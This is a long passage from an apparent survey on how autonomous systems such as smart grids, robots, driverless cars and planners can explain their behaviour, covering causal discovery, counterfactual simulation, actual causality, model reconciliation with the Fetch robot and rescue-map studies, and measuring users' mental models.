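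The 2024 test was a feasibility study on one month of readings. Ehrenmüller, Diwold and colleagues (2025) evaluated a later version in *Enhancing Transparency in Smart Grids*, using the garage and a simulated group of energy users. Its explanations were 82% accurate on average, and experts found it highly usable. An operator can inspect each link in an explanation, which makes errors easier to find. Event detection, the first step, is harder to inspect because the framework treats it as a black box. If the detector misses a surge at station 4, the software can't identify that surge as the cause.

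### Missing links and hidden causes

The experts' graph can also be incomplete. Experts had developed the garage's graph over several workshops. *Data-Driven Augmentation of Expert Causal Knowledge in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ehrenmüller, Kook and colleagues, 2025) checked it against data from 12 of the garage's sensors.

Their method uses Granger causality, which is based on prediction. If the graph contains no route from X to Y, past values of X shouldn't improve a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past and any other relevant variables. If they do improve it, the graph is probably missing something.

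The graph implied 1,025 such statements, and the data contradicted 11 of them, all about the battery's charge level. In ten of these, the power flowing through the battery helped to predict its charge level, which is unsurprising because that power charges and discharges it. Experts can leave out a link because it seems too obvious to mention, and software lacks the common sense to fill it in.

The remaining, less obvious result was that the garage's total power use helped to predict the battery's charge level, even after the test had accounted for the power used by all the charging stations. Either total power affects the charge level directly, or something that no sensor measures affects both. The data can't show which, so the corrected graph marks the link as ambiguous, for the experts to resolve. The tests also assume linear relationships, and can raise false alarms if that assumption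 is wrong.

A hidden common cause can lead to bad advice as well as a wrong explanation. Suppose a timer starts the ventilation and the battery charging at the same moment every evening. The ventilation causes an overload, but the graph includes neither the ventilation nor the timer. Because the battery began charging just before every overload, the software reports the charging as the cause. The operator therefore moves the charging to the morning, but the overloads continue.

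Experiments can expose this kind of mistake. Ehrenmüller, Kook and colleagues suggest disconnecting a charger or starting a fast-charging session to see what changes. *To do or not to do*, a study using a simulated smart home, combines such experiments with ordinary observations to learn a causal model. Its method also allows for variables that nobody can change, such as the weather in a real home.

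### Simulating what else could have happened

Building a complete causal graph takes a lot of work, and most of the graph is irrelevant to any one question. *CIRCE* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2024) looks only for the cause of the event the user asks about. The software creates variations of the situation just before the event, runs each one forward in a simulator, and records whether the event still happens. It then trains a small decision tree on the results and reads a sufficient cause from it, which is a set of conditions under which the event happens.

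Suppose the blinds in a smart home close because a rule shuts them above 24°C. A rule trace would give the temperature as the reason. CIRCE looks for the circumstances behind it, which here might be that the sun was shining and the windows were shut. That answer is more useful to someone who wants the blinds open, because they can open a window. Akbari and Drechsler explain that CIRCE isn't meant to recover the conditions already written in the rules.

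Reyd and colleagues tested CIRCE in several simulated smart-home scenarios and found that it gave relevant answers to a range of questions and scaled well with the number of variables. CIRCE assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. A heating system that adapts to the past week's temperatures would break this assumption unless the state included those temperatures.

Any method that samples alternatives can miss rare conditions. If a condition appears in one of every 1,000 random variations, a set of 500 simulations has a 61% chance of missing it. The tree would then omit that condition, even if it caused the event. Engineers can deliberately add rare cases, but then the proportions in the tree no longer show how common those cases are.

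A simulator can also be wrong about the world. Imagine a car that hits a box on the road at 50 km/h without braking. An investigator asks whether it could have stopped if it had braked 20 metres before the box. Ignoring any delay, the stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. If the simulator assumes a dry road and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car stops after 12 metres. If the road was wet and the brakes could achieve only 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres and hits the box.

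Comparing an unchanged re-run with the original, as advised earlier, would not expose this error. The car never braked, so the re-run matches the record whatever grip value the simulator uses. A builder should instead repeat the simulation across the plausible range of conditions. If the result changes within that range, the car should answer, "I would have stopped on a dry road, but I don't know how wet it was."

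Robots can also use simulation to explain strange perceptions. Marfil and colleagues describe robots that recreate a scene internally and rerun the perception until they find a possible cause of the anomaly. For example, if a cup vanishes from view, a robot could test in simulation whether a box now hides it. If the simulated view matched the real one, the box would still be only a possible explanation, since someone might have taken the cup.

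### When two causes would have been enough

A sufficient cause isn't always what people mean by "the cause". The usual test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it, but this test fails when a backup would have produced the same event. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) use a classic example in *Searching for actual causes*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the usual test implies her throw wasn't a cause.

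Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, developed a definition that avoids this result. A set of facts C is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

- C and the event both happened.
- There is a change to C that prevents the event, if we hold some other facts, W, as they actually were.
- No smaller part of C meets these conditions.

Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. Removing Billy's throw changes nothing, because Suzy's rock still hits.

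The definition also helps with the motorway car, which would have left to refuel even without the jam. Suppose the execution record shows that the jam triggered the turn and the fuel rule never fired. If the car stays on the motorway in a re-run that removes the jam and keeps the fuel rule from firing, as in the real drive, then the jam was the cause.

At the roadworks, the oncoming car and the priority vehicle were each enough for a refusal. The definition treats the pair as the cause because the decision changes only if both are removed.

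Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The software can leave each yes-or-no variable alone, hold it at its actual value or change it, so n variables give 3ⁿ combinations, and 20 variables give about 3.5 billion. Reyd and colleagues therefore search only the most promising combinations, using a simulation or a causal model to check whether the event still happens. They tested this on a system of yes-or-no variables and on versions with more possible values, hidden workings or random behaviour. The algorithms found the causes approximately, with fewer wrong or missing ones when given more computing time.

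They also warn against presenting the results directly as explanations. The bottle wouldn't have broken without gravity, but that isn't what someone asking about the bottle wants to know. Software has to filter the causes for relevance, which depends on what the recipient expects.

Applying the definition to machines takes extra care because their actions affect what happens next. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) notes that earlier practical uses involved classifiers, which only turn an input into a label, and shows that reusing the method unchanged can produce incorrect explanations. For example, if a car had braked two seconds earlier, the driver behind would have reacted, so a simulation can't reuse that driver's recorded movements. A follow-up, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026), extends the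 approach to inputs that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. In tests on autonomous-driving systems, the extended method guided the search for explanations more effectively than the earlier one.

### Causal models for agents that learn

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have no explicit model of its world, so researchers sometimes add one to explain the agent's actions. Prashan Madumal and colleagues did this in 2020 for agents playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. Their action influence model adds the agent's actions to a structural causal model, which uses equations to describe how variables affect each other. For example, building barracks allows a player to train soldiers, who can then destroy enemy units. If someone asks why the agent built barracks, the software can follow this chain from the action to the goal.

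In a user study, 120 people watched agents play and received explanations of the agents' actions. Those given causal explanations predicted the agents' behaviour better than those given simpler ones. Prediction is a fairly demanding test, because people can't pass it just by finding an explanation convincing.

According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the main weakness is that designers have to build the causal model by hand. This is harder for a street or a kitchen than for a game, whose rules are known. Later work has tried to learn the structure instead. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns a causal graph for agents that have no world model of their own, and it predicted behaviour in four standard test environments. A group of experts found its explanations useful, but the group was too small for a statistical comparison. Graphs with hundreds of variables are still difficult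 to learn and display.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. The tests used two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the actual results, so the model could be used to answer questions like "What would have happened if I had fired the other engine?" Its explanations also varied 82% less than random ones, but this is weak evidence that they are correct, because an explanation can be stable and wrong. Accurate predictions in ordinary operation also don't guarantee accurate predictions for actions the agent rarely takes, which "what if" questions are often about.

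Like the stand-in models in the previous section, these models can also produce explanations that are not faithful to the agent. A causal chain from barracks to victory can describe the game accurately even if the agent built barracks out of a habit it learned in training. The environment model is enough to support "Barracks allow me to train soldiers", but "I built barracks in order to train soldiers" needs evidence about the agent's policy.

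### Finding the assumption that failed

Sometimes a system behaves correctly but not as an observer expected, because the system and the observer have different information. In *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026) study a wind turbine that has to explain itself to the wind park's controller, another machine. The controller orders normal operation, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead.

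The method uses two models of the turbine. The turbine's own model includes internal states such as acceleration and blade adjustment. The controller's model has only three: shutdown, reduced speed and normal operation. There are also three sets of assumptions:

- Γ_A contains the controller's side: it has ordered normal operation.
- Γ_C connects the two: a turbine that receives this order must operate normally.
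- Γ_E contains what the turbine knows: the wind speed is above 100 m/s, the battery is charged, and the blades must adjust when the wind is too strong.

Software combines both models and all the assumptions into one logical formula, which covers a fixed number of time steps. A solver then checks whether all its statements can be true together. If so, the turbine is behaving as expected and there is nothing to explain. If not, the solver returns a set of statements that contradict each other. The software removes one of the turbine's assumptions from that set, starting with the one with the highest weight, and checks again. It repeats this until the contradiction disappears, and the removed assumptions are the explanation.

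For the turbine, the explanation is that the wind speed is above 100 m/s. (The threshold is artificial, since real turbines usually shut down at around 25 m/s.) The software removes this statement from the formula, although it is true. The controller's unstated expectation that the wind would be moderate was wrong.

In a second example, a traffic controller orders two self-driving cars to proceed, and the first one brakes because it has detected a pedestrian. The contradiction involves both the detection and the rule that a car must stop when it detects someone, and removing either would resolve it. The software named the pedestrian, but with different weights it could have named the rule. Whoever sets the weights influences whether people discuss the pedestrian or the car's caution.

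The method gave the correct explanation in every test, but both scenarios were simple and their assumptions included the right answer. An explanation can't include anything that isn't on the software's list. If ice slows the turbine and nobody has included ice, the explanation will be missing or wrong. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the explanation will repeat the error, because the list contains the detector's report and not the actual pedestrian.

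Speed is another limit. Increasing the number of cars from one to ten raised the computing time only from 0.07 to 0.60 seconds, but a more detailed turbine model, with 31 states instead of 10 and longer sequences of events, raised it from 0.22 to 71.5 seconds. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider this too slow for a running system. They plan to store explanations for expected problems in advance, which would be fast but would not help with unexpected problems.

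### People the system did not see

Designers can easily forget to list the assumption that nobody outside the model was involved. Suppose a household robot leaves milk on the table and returns to find it gone. Its environment model contains one other person, Anna, who was in the kitchen earlier. If the software considers only the people in its model, it will conclude that Anna took the milk, even though a visitor may have put it in the refrigerator.

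More sensor data from the robot's own viewpoint might not help, because the visitor was never in view. A better model would include an "unknown person" as a possible cause, with a probability that depends on how long the robot was away and how many people use the kitchen. The robot could then say, "The milk was on the table at 9:10 and gone at 9:25. I didn't see who moved it." Someone in the household may know who did.

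Predictions about people need similar care. The motorway car assumes that most drivers will stay in the queue. If their navigation systems all recommend the same exit, the queue may shrink and the slower road may fill up. "The motorway will take about 20 minutes longer" leaves out that assumption, but adding "at the current rate" would at least hint at it.

### Putting the uncertainty in the right place

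An explanation often combines a decision, which the system recorded, with a claim about the world, which it estimated. It should express uncertainty only about the claim. If the record shows that the detector's alarm triggered the brakes, "I may have braked because of a person" is a poor explanation because it casts doubt on the recorded cause. "I braked because my detector reported a person, but I don't know whether anyone was there" is better.

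Naming the source and the time also helps. "A traffic report at 17:02 described a jam" remains true after the jam has cleared, and the passenger can judge how old the information is. If the log labels measurements and inferences separately, the explanation should distinguish them too. In the garage, "the battery was charging when the overload began" is a measurement, while "the battery caused the overload" is an inference.

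If the evidence leaves several causes open, the explanation should include them, because giving only one would make a guess look like a finding. When their results are ambiguous, Ehrenmüller, Kook and colleagues say that either one variable affects the other directly or an unobserved process affects both. Software could similarly tell an operator, "Either the battery contributed to the overload, or something that no sensor measures affected both."

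Numbers are useful when they come from similar situations. "On this road, about one in three of these alarms is a real person" is more informative than "95% accurate", and an engineer could check it against the records. During emergency braking, the car only has time to say "Possible person ahead". It can give the number later if someone asks, along with the place and conditions it applies to.

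## Choosing what to say when the recipient's beliefs are known

A system with good records and good models of itself and its surroundings can say far more true things about an action than the listener wants to hear. The household robot going to the pantry, for example, only needs to tell its user that the cold drink in the refrigerator is gone.

Model reconciliation selects useful statements by finding the beliefs that make the system's choice look wrong and correcting them. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) gives a fuller account. In its basic form, the method assumes that the recipient model is correct, so the system knows exactly what the person believes. This is a strong assumption, but some situations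 come close to meeting it. Members of a rescue team may all start with the same blueprint of a building, and people who used a robot before a software update probably still expect it to behave as it did. If an explanation that should have worked leaves the person unconvinced, the system can infer that its recipient model is wrong and ask for more information, as Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*.

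### Two models of one task

Researchers developed the method for planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A planning problem has four parts:

- facts that can be true or false, such as "the arm is tucked"
- actions, each with a cost, preconditions (facts that must be true before the action) and effects (facts that it makes true or false)
- the facts that are true at the start
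- the facts that must be true at the end

A plan π is a sequence of actions. Its cost in a model M, written C(π, M), is the total cost of its actions if the plan reaches the goal in that model, and infinite otherwise. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M, and π is best in M if C(π, M) = C*(M).

Let S be the system's model of the problem and H the recipient model, which describes the problem as the person sees it. The two can differ in any of the four parts. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people don't store their beliefs as planning files, so the system uses H only to predict what the person would expect.

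Suppose the system's plan is best in S but not in H. A complete explanation is a set of corrections E that makes the plan best in the person's eyes too:

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

Here H + E is the recipient model after the person has accepted the corrections. Each correction either adds something from S that is missing from H or removes something from H that is not in S. This rule prevents the system from inventing falsehoods that would make its plan look best. A complete explanation can still be inaccurate, because S may be wrong about the world, for example if a robot's map is outdated.

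A complete explanation answers the question "Why this plan?", which implicitly compares the plan with every alternative. If the person names a foil f, as in "Why not take the other corridor?", the system only has to show that its plan works and costs less than the foil:

C(π, H + E) < C(f, H + E)

### The robot that has to tuck in its arm

Fetch is a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. Before it drives, it has to tuck in its arm and crouch, or it may topple over. Its plan for carrying a block to another place has four steps: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block. The plan has no separate step for crouching because Fetch lowers its torso whenever it tucks in its arm.

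A new user is unlikely to know this and would expect three steps: pick up the block, move, put it down. The user's model differs from the robot's in three ways:

- a: moving requires a tucked arm.
- b: moving requires a crouch.
- c: tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The robot can give any combination of these corrections, so there are eight possible sets, including the empty one. The table shows the best plan the user could think of after hearing each set, assuming every action costs 1.

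| Corrections | Best plan in the user's eyes | How the robot's four-step plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| a | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |
| b | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | Impossible, because the robot never crouches |
| c | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| a, b | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | Impossible, because the robot never crouches |
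| a, c | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |
| b, c | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Best, but tied with another plan |
| a, b, c | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |

The shortest complete explanation is a, "I have to tuck in my arm before I move." It works until the user learns b, perhaps from the manual. They will then think that the robot needs separate steps for tucking and crouching, and that its plan can't work, even though everything they have learned is true.

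The pairs a, c and b, c don't have this weakness, because each leaves only one fact to learn, and learning it gives the user all three. Sreedharan and colleagues use b and c as their example, but a and c are just as short and probably better. A user who knows only b and c can still think of a plan with the same cost as the robot's, in which the robot crouches without tucking. If they ask "Why didn't you just crouch?", b and c don't answer the question. A user who knows a and c can see that crouching would leave the arm untucked.

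The right choice also depends on what the user is going to do. Correction a is enough for someone who only has to approve the plan. Someone who drives the robot by hand might tuck in the arm, raise the torso again and then set off, so they need all three corrections.

### Four kinds of explanation

Sreedharan and colleagues compare explanations by four properties: completeness (defined above), conciseness, monotonicity and computability. They measure conciseness by counting corrections. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the same framework, treats this count as only a first approximation to an explanation's complexity. An explanation E is monotonic if the plan stays best in H + E′ for every set of true corrections E′ that contains E, so that no further true corrections can spoil the explanation. Computability is how easily software can find the explanation.

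| Explanation | Content | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | For Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | a, b, c |
| Plan patch | Every difference about the actions in the plan | Not always | Yes | Not always | Yes | a, b, c |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan best | Yes | Yes | Not always | Often not | a |
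| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that make the plan best and keep it so | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not | a, c or b, c |

A plan patch explains only the actions the system is going to take, so it can omit facts about the alternatives that the system rejected. In the example of the car on the motorway, the jam is on the stretch that the car's plan avoids, so a plan patch would leave it out. The passenger might instead hear about a new speed limit on the slower road.

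A plan patch can also be long. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the four types on standard planning problems, simulating a person's gaps in knowledge by deleting random parts of the system's model. In planetary rover problems with ten differences between the models, the plan patch contained nine or ten corrections, while the minimally complete explanation needed only one or two. In block-stacking problems, also with ten differences, minimally complete explanations had two or three corrections and minimally monotonic ones had three to five. The reduction was much smaller in delivery problems, where at least four of the five differences mattered.

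Whether an explanation needs to be monotonic depends on how long the person will work with the system. Sreedharan and colleagues compare explanations that aren't monotonic to teaching Newton's physics at school and Einstein's at university, which is acceptable if the later lesson comes with its own explanation. A visitor who sees the Fetch robot once can manage with a shorter explanation that isn't monotonic. For someone who will use the robot every day and gradually learn more about it, one extra correction at the start is worth including.

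Several explanations are often equally short, and people may not find them equally good. In an earlier study by the same group, people tended to prefer explanations about the effects of actions. Software can account for these preferences by giving each correction a weight and looking for the set with the lowest total weight. A builder could also set the weights to favour facts that matter for safety.

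### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the software searches through possible versions of the recipient model:

1. Start with the recipient model as it is, with no corrections.
2. Take the version with the fewest corrections so far and find the cheapest plan in it.
3. If the system's plan costs no more than that, stop and give these corrections as the explanation.
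4. Otherwise, make a new version for each correction that could still be added, and go back to step 2.

The search tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, so the first set that works is the smallest. Among sets of equal size, it starts with corrections to actions in the system's plan or in the plan the person would currently expect. At least one of the missing corrections must be about those actions, because no other correction could change which of the two plans is better.

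To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the software starts from the system's model and puts the user's mistakes back one at a time, looking for the largest set that can safely stay uncorrected. For Fetch, putting back the mistake about c makes the plan look impossible, so the explanation has to include c. The robot can leave either a or b uncorrected, but not both, because the user would then see no reason to tuck. If leaving a set of mistakes uncorrected makes the plan look wrong, the software can skip every larger set that contains it. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, skipping these sets reduced the number of model versions the software had to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

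The main difficulty is that n differences give 2ⁿ possible sets of corrections, and testing each set means solving a planning problem, which can itself be slow. In one block-stacking problem, finding the minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 seconds with five, 600 seconds with seven and 6,850 seconds (nearly two hours) with ten. These times are from 2017 and faster computers help, but each extra difference can still double the number of sets.

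Chakraborti and colleagues tried to save time by replacing the search for the cheapest plan with three quicker checks:

- The system's plan reaches the goal in the corrected model.
- The plan has become cheaper than it was in the original recipient model, or the plan the person expected no longer works.
- Every action in the plan achieves something that a later action or the goal needs.

A plan can pass all three without being the best. In two of the twelve test problems, this method returned three corrections although the shortest complete explanation had five, so its explanations must have been incomplete. In the other ten, its explanations were as long as the exact ones, but it saved little time.

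*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) uses a solver for logical formulas instead. If all actions cost the same, a plan with n steps is best when no shorter plan reaches the goal. The software therefore looks for the smallest set of corrections that lets the solver prove the goal cannot be reached in fewer than n steps.

A manufacturer can shorten the wait by doing the search for common tasks before it sells the robot, since most new users of Fetch will probably have the same three gaps in their knowledge. This doesn't work for a robot in a collapsed building, where the differences arise during the mission.

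### How people explain plans and understand explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*, tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map. Its commander, outside, has the original map, which doesn't show the rubble that now blocks some corridors or the collapsed walls that have opened new ones.

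In one study, 22 people played the robot. Each saw both maps and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve participants had to convince the commander that each plan worked and was the best one, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. Very few people in either group gave plan patches.

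People were brief only when the instructions required it. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that full explanations were popular because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit. With hundreds of differences, people might well have been more selective without being told to be. The study can't show that people naturally explain plans by correcting beliefs, because the instructions asked them to mark corrections on a map.

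Most participants agreed that the corrections were necessary, but fewer thought they were sufficient, and many added notes. Some compared the costs of different routes, or argued against a particular route the commander might have had in mind. Others left out facts the commander could work out once the robot had finished. For instance, if the robot has come through a corridor, the commander can tell it wasn't blocked. An explanation given afterwards can therefore be shorter than one given in advance.

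In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They looked at 12 maps, each with a plan from the robot, and had to decide whether the plan was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could also pass without penalty. On half of the maps, everyone saw the robot's best plan, and those who asked for an explanation received a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation at random.

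The great majority of people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. They also noticed when a plan patch showed only that the plan would work. This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, because participants had to use the explanation to reach a conclusion. However, maps are unusually easy, since people can see at a glance what a correction changes. A list of changed preconditions would probably be harder to use.

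The theory was less successful at predicting when people would ask. About 40% of the time, participants didn't ask for an explanation even though the plan was not the best one on their own map. Losing points for asking was probably not the main reason. A correct answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by just over 7 percentage points. Chakraborti and colleagues think that people often failed to work out what their own map implied. Someone who hadn't spotted a shorter route would have had no reason to question the plan. The accuracy figures cover only people who asked, so it is unclear how many of the others misjudged the plan.

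Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was the best one on their map. The figure comes from only 40 cases, and the game encouraged caution, because participants believed they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan. They may also have asked because it is hard to check that a route is the shortest, even with a correct map.

A system can notice that an explanation may be needed by monitoring its own behaviour or watching the person. If it has a recipient model, it can also check whether its plan is best in that model, and offer an explanation if it isn't. In this study, that check would have prompted explanations for many people who hadn't asked, and missed some who wanted one. The system should therefore still answer questions about plans that it expects the person to accept.

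### Doing what the person expects

A system can also avoid the need for an explanation by changing its plan. Researchers call a plan *explicable* if it works in the system's model and its cost in the recipient model is close to the lowest possible:

C(π, H) ≈ C*(H)

Fetch can't follow the plan the user expects, because doing so would tip it over. In other cases, following the expected plan is possible but wasteful. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) gives the example of a Mars rover that can hold all its samples at once after a software update. A Martian who has watched the older version believes that the rover must collect and report soil and rock samples before it can photograph anything. To meet this expectation, the rover would have to add five unnecessary steps to a task that only requires driving to the right place and taking a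 picture.

The system can also compromise, with a plan that is somewhat more expensive but needs less explaining. Chakraborti and colleagues choose the plan and explanation together. The plan must be best in the corrected recipient model, and the software minimises

|E| + α × (C(π, S) − C*(S))

where |E| is the number of corrections and the bracket is the extra cost of the plan compared with the system's best one. The number α says how many corrections the system should be willing to give to save one unit of cost. If α is high, it follows its own best plan and explains it. If α is low, it does more or less what the person expects.

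The maps from the study show how much this can cost:

| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The plan the person expects | 0 | 16 |

The expected plan costs almost three times as much as the best one. With these averages in the formula, the robot's best plan scores 2.5, the compromise 1 + 3α and the expected plan 10.5α. The robot should follow its own best plan if α is above 0.5, and do what the person expects only if α is below about 0.13. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the averages come from different maps.

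Sometimes even the most explicable plan needs an explanation. In one demonstration, the commander expects the robot to use a corridor that rubble has blocked. The robot can clear another passage and tell the commander only that the expected corridor is blocked, or it can take a quicker route through newly opened passages, which requires three corrections to the commander's beliefs.

Participants asked about compromise plans roughly as often as about the robot's best plans, because both looked wrong on their maps. Compromise plans benefit a robot with a slow radio link, which has less to send, more than they benefit the commander. Participants also differed a good deal in how readily they asked for explanations. They seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so a single value of α is unlikely to suit everyone.

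Doing what people expect makes most sense when it is only slightly worse than the system's best plan, or when the system can't talk to the people affected. A driverless car can't explain itself to every pedestrian, so it should usually cross a junction the way they expect. Telling the passenger on the motorway about the jam takes much less time than sitting in it. Explicable behaviour also leaves the mistaken belief uncorrected, so the system has to follow the worse plan every time. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot whose software has just changed should introduce the change gradually, explaining part of the update and otherwise behaving as before until its users have caught up.

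### People do not search for the best plan

The definition of a complete explanation assumes that people can find the best plan in their own model as reliably as a planner can. The rescue study suggests that they often can't, and Sreedharan and colleagues discuss two ways to relax the assumption. One is to accept a plan that is nearly the best:

C(π, H + E) − C*(H + E) < δ

The other approach is to compare the system's plan only with a few good alternatives that the person is likely to think of. Both approaches can shorten explanations, since the system has fewer alternatives to rule out.

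The tolerance δ can let the robot leave out a correction that matters for safety. Fetch's plan has four steps and the user expects three, so if δ is 2, the difference is small enough to ignore and the robot doesn't have to explain anything. Someone who is only watching probably won't mind the extra step, but a user who takes over the controls won't have been told that the arm must be tucked, and may drive off with it stretched out. A builder should list the corrections that matter for safety and have the system give them even if the plan looks reasonable without them.

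Neither change helps people who ask about a plan that is already the best one in their own model. They need help comparing the plan with the alternatives, since they have no false belief to correct. Some participants in the rescue study gave this help unprompted by adding up the total for each route. A system could do the same and follow the correction with its consequence: "The east corridor is blocked, so your route would take 16 minutes and mine takes 6."

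*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) bases its explanations entirely on comparisons between plans. If a passenger asks "Why didn't you stay on the motorway?", the software adds "stay on the motorway" to its own model as a temporary constraint, plans again and compares the two plans. The paper treats this as a special case of model reconciliation in which only the system's model changes, and only temporarily. The great advantage is that the system needs no model of the recipient, because the question supplies the alternative. But the answer "Staying on would have taken 20 minutes longer" doesn't tell the passenger about the traffic jam. If they thought the road was clear, they may not believe the answer.

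### When nobody can compute the best plan

A more technical objection concerns hybrid systems, in which continuous quantities such as speed or battery charge change alongside discrete steps such as "pick up the block". Most physical robots are hybrid systems. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) points out that optimal planning for these systems is undecidable, so no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. Even whether a plan exists is undecidable in general. A method that has to find an optimal plan at every step of its search is therefore unreliable for hybrid systems. Sarwar also doubts that an explanation generally needs an optimal plan.

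Sarwar's alternative deals with tasks that the system can't do although the person thinks it can. It limits the number of steps in a plan, then goes through the plans the person might expect and shows why each one fails. In the main example, a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a cell at least six cells away. Its battery holds 10 units of charge, and crossing a cell normally uses 2, so it can't get there without stopping at the charging station. The person knows this. They don't know about some of the obstacles, or about an oil spill that makes the wheels slip and doubles the charge used in certain cells. The software works as follows:

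1. It picks a route that looks open on the person's map, ignoring the battery for now.
2. It checks the route on the robot's map. If there is an obstacle, as there is in cell 20 on one route, it tells the person, who can then rule out every other route through that cell.
3. If the way is clear, it checks the battery using the person's own figures. If the battery would run out even then, the person wouldn't expect this route to work, and the software moves on to the next one.
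4. Otherwise, it checks the battery using the real figures. If the robot would run out of charge, the software finds a smallest set of conditions that can't all be met together, and uses it to point to the oily cells.

The software repeats this until the person's model contains no more routes that seem to work. In tests on the warehouse and a system that controls a water level, explaining why a single plan failed took 0.2 seconds on average, so a robot could answer "Why not this way?" almost at once. Going through all the plans took 1,387 seconds, or about 23 minutes. In the warehouse, the software could discard about 44% of the plans without looking for an explanation.

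This avoids the undecidable problem by making a weaker claim. The robot can say "No route of up to 12 cells works", but a longer route might. A planner that stops at a time limit proves even less. When Sarwar and colleagues banned one action in a simple driving task, two planners found no alternative plan within ten seconds, which doesn't show that there is none. After such a result, a system could fairly say "I haven't found a way to do it without braking", but not "It can't be done without braking".

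The method also considers only which plans are possible, not which is best, so it can't explain the system's choice to a person whose plan would work but take longer. The condition for a named foil covers that case. It requires the system to compare two given plans, which is usually much easier than finding the best plan. The system can then justify saying "My route is quicker than yours", but not "My route is the quickest". Many practical planners stop at the first good plan they find, so they can often justify only the weaker claim.

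*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) objects to the focus on optimal plans and to the assumption that the robot knows what the person believes. People who depend on an assistive robot can't be expected to describe everything they believe about their home. In the paper's system, a language model receives the user's question, the robot's world model and its database of objects, and predicts where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's. If the user asks why the robot is going to the kitchen for a cup, the language model might infer that they think there is one on the table, and the robot could reply that the table was empty when it last looked. This explanation doesn't require a recipient model written in advance or a proof that the plan is optimal. The robot has no record of what the user believes, so it can check its statement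 about the table against its records but not the language model's prediction about the user.

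## Finding out what the recipient believes

A system can correct a false belief only if it has some idea that the person holds it. The system cannot observe beliefs directly, so it must assume them, ask about them, or infer them from what people say and do. Researchers who study how people understand machines face the same problem, so builders can borrow their methods.

### Measuring a mental model

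Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's internal picture of how something works. People use this picture to reason about a system and predict what it will do, and they build it while using the system, starting from what they already know and expect. A wrong mental model can do damage. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a coding agent. Programmers often keep a list, called .gitignore, of files that their version-control software should leave out. A programmer who wrongly believes that the agent can't read those files may let it send sensitive data to an outside company.

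There are four main ways to measure a mental model:

- Researchers interview people or give them open questions, such as "How does the car decide when to brake?"
- Participants think aloud while they use the system, or teach someone else how it works.
- Participants fill in comprehension scales or predict what the system will do next.
- Participants draw the system or sort cards that represent its parts.

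These methods can give different results for the same person. A passenger might predict a car's braking well from experience but draw a diagram with no sensors in it. Interviews and drawings capture what people can express, while prediction tests capture what they expect. However, someone can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Prediction tests probably suit model reconciliation best, because the system uses its recipient model to work out which plan the person would expect. The variety of methods makes studies hard to compare. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that researchers don't use the concept of a mental model consistently.

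### What passengers know and what they should know

Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019), in *I Drive — You Trust*, measured mental models to decide what a driverless car should show its passengers. They began with eight interviews, in which experts divided the car's work into perception, deliberation and action. The experts thought a picture of the car's surroundings would be enough for most passengers, and how the car plans its exact path would be too complex.

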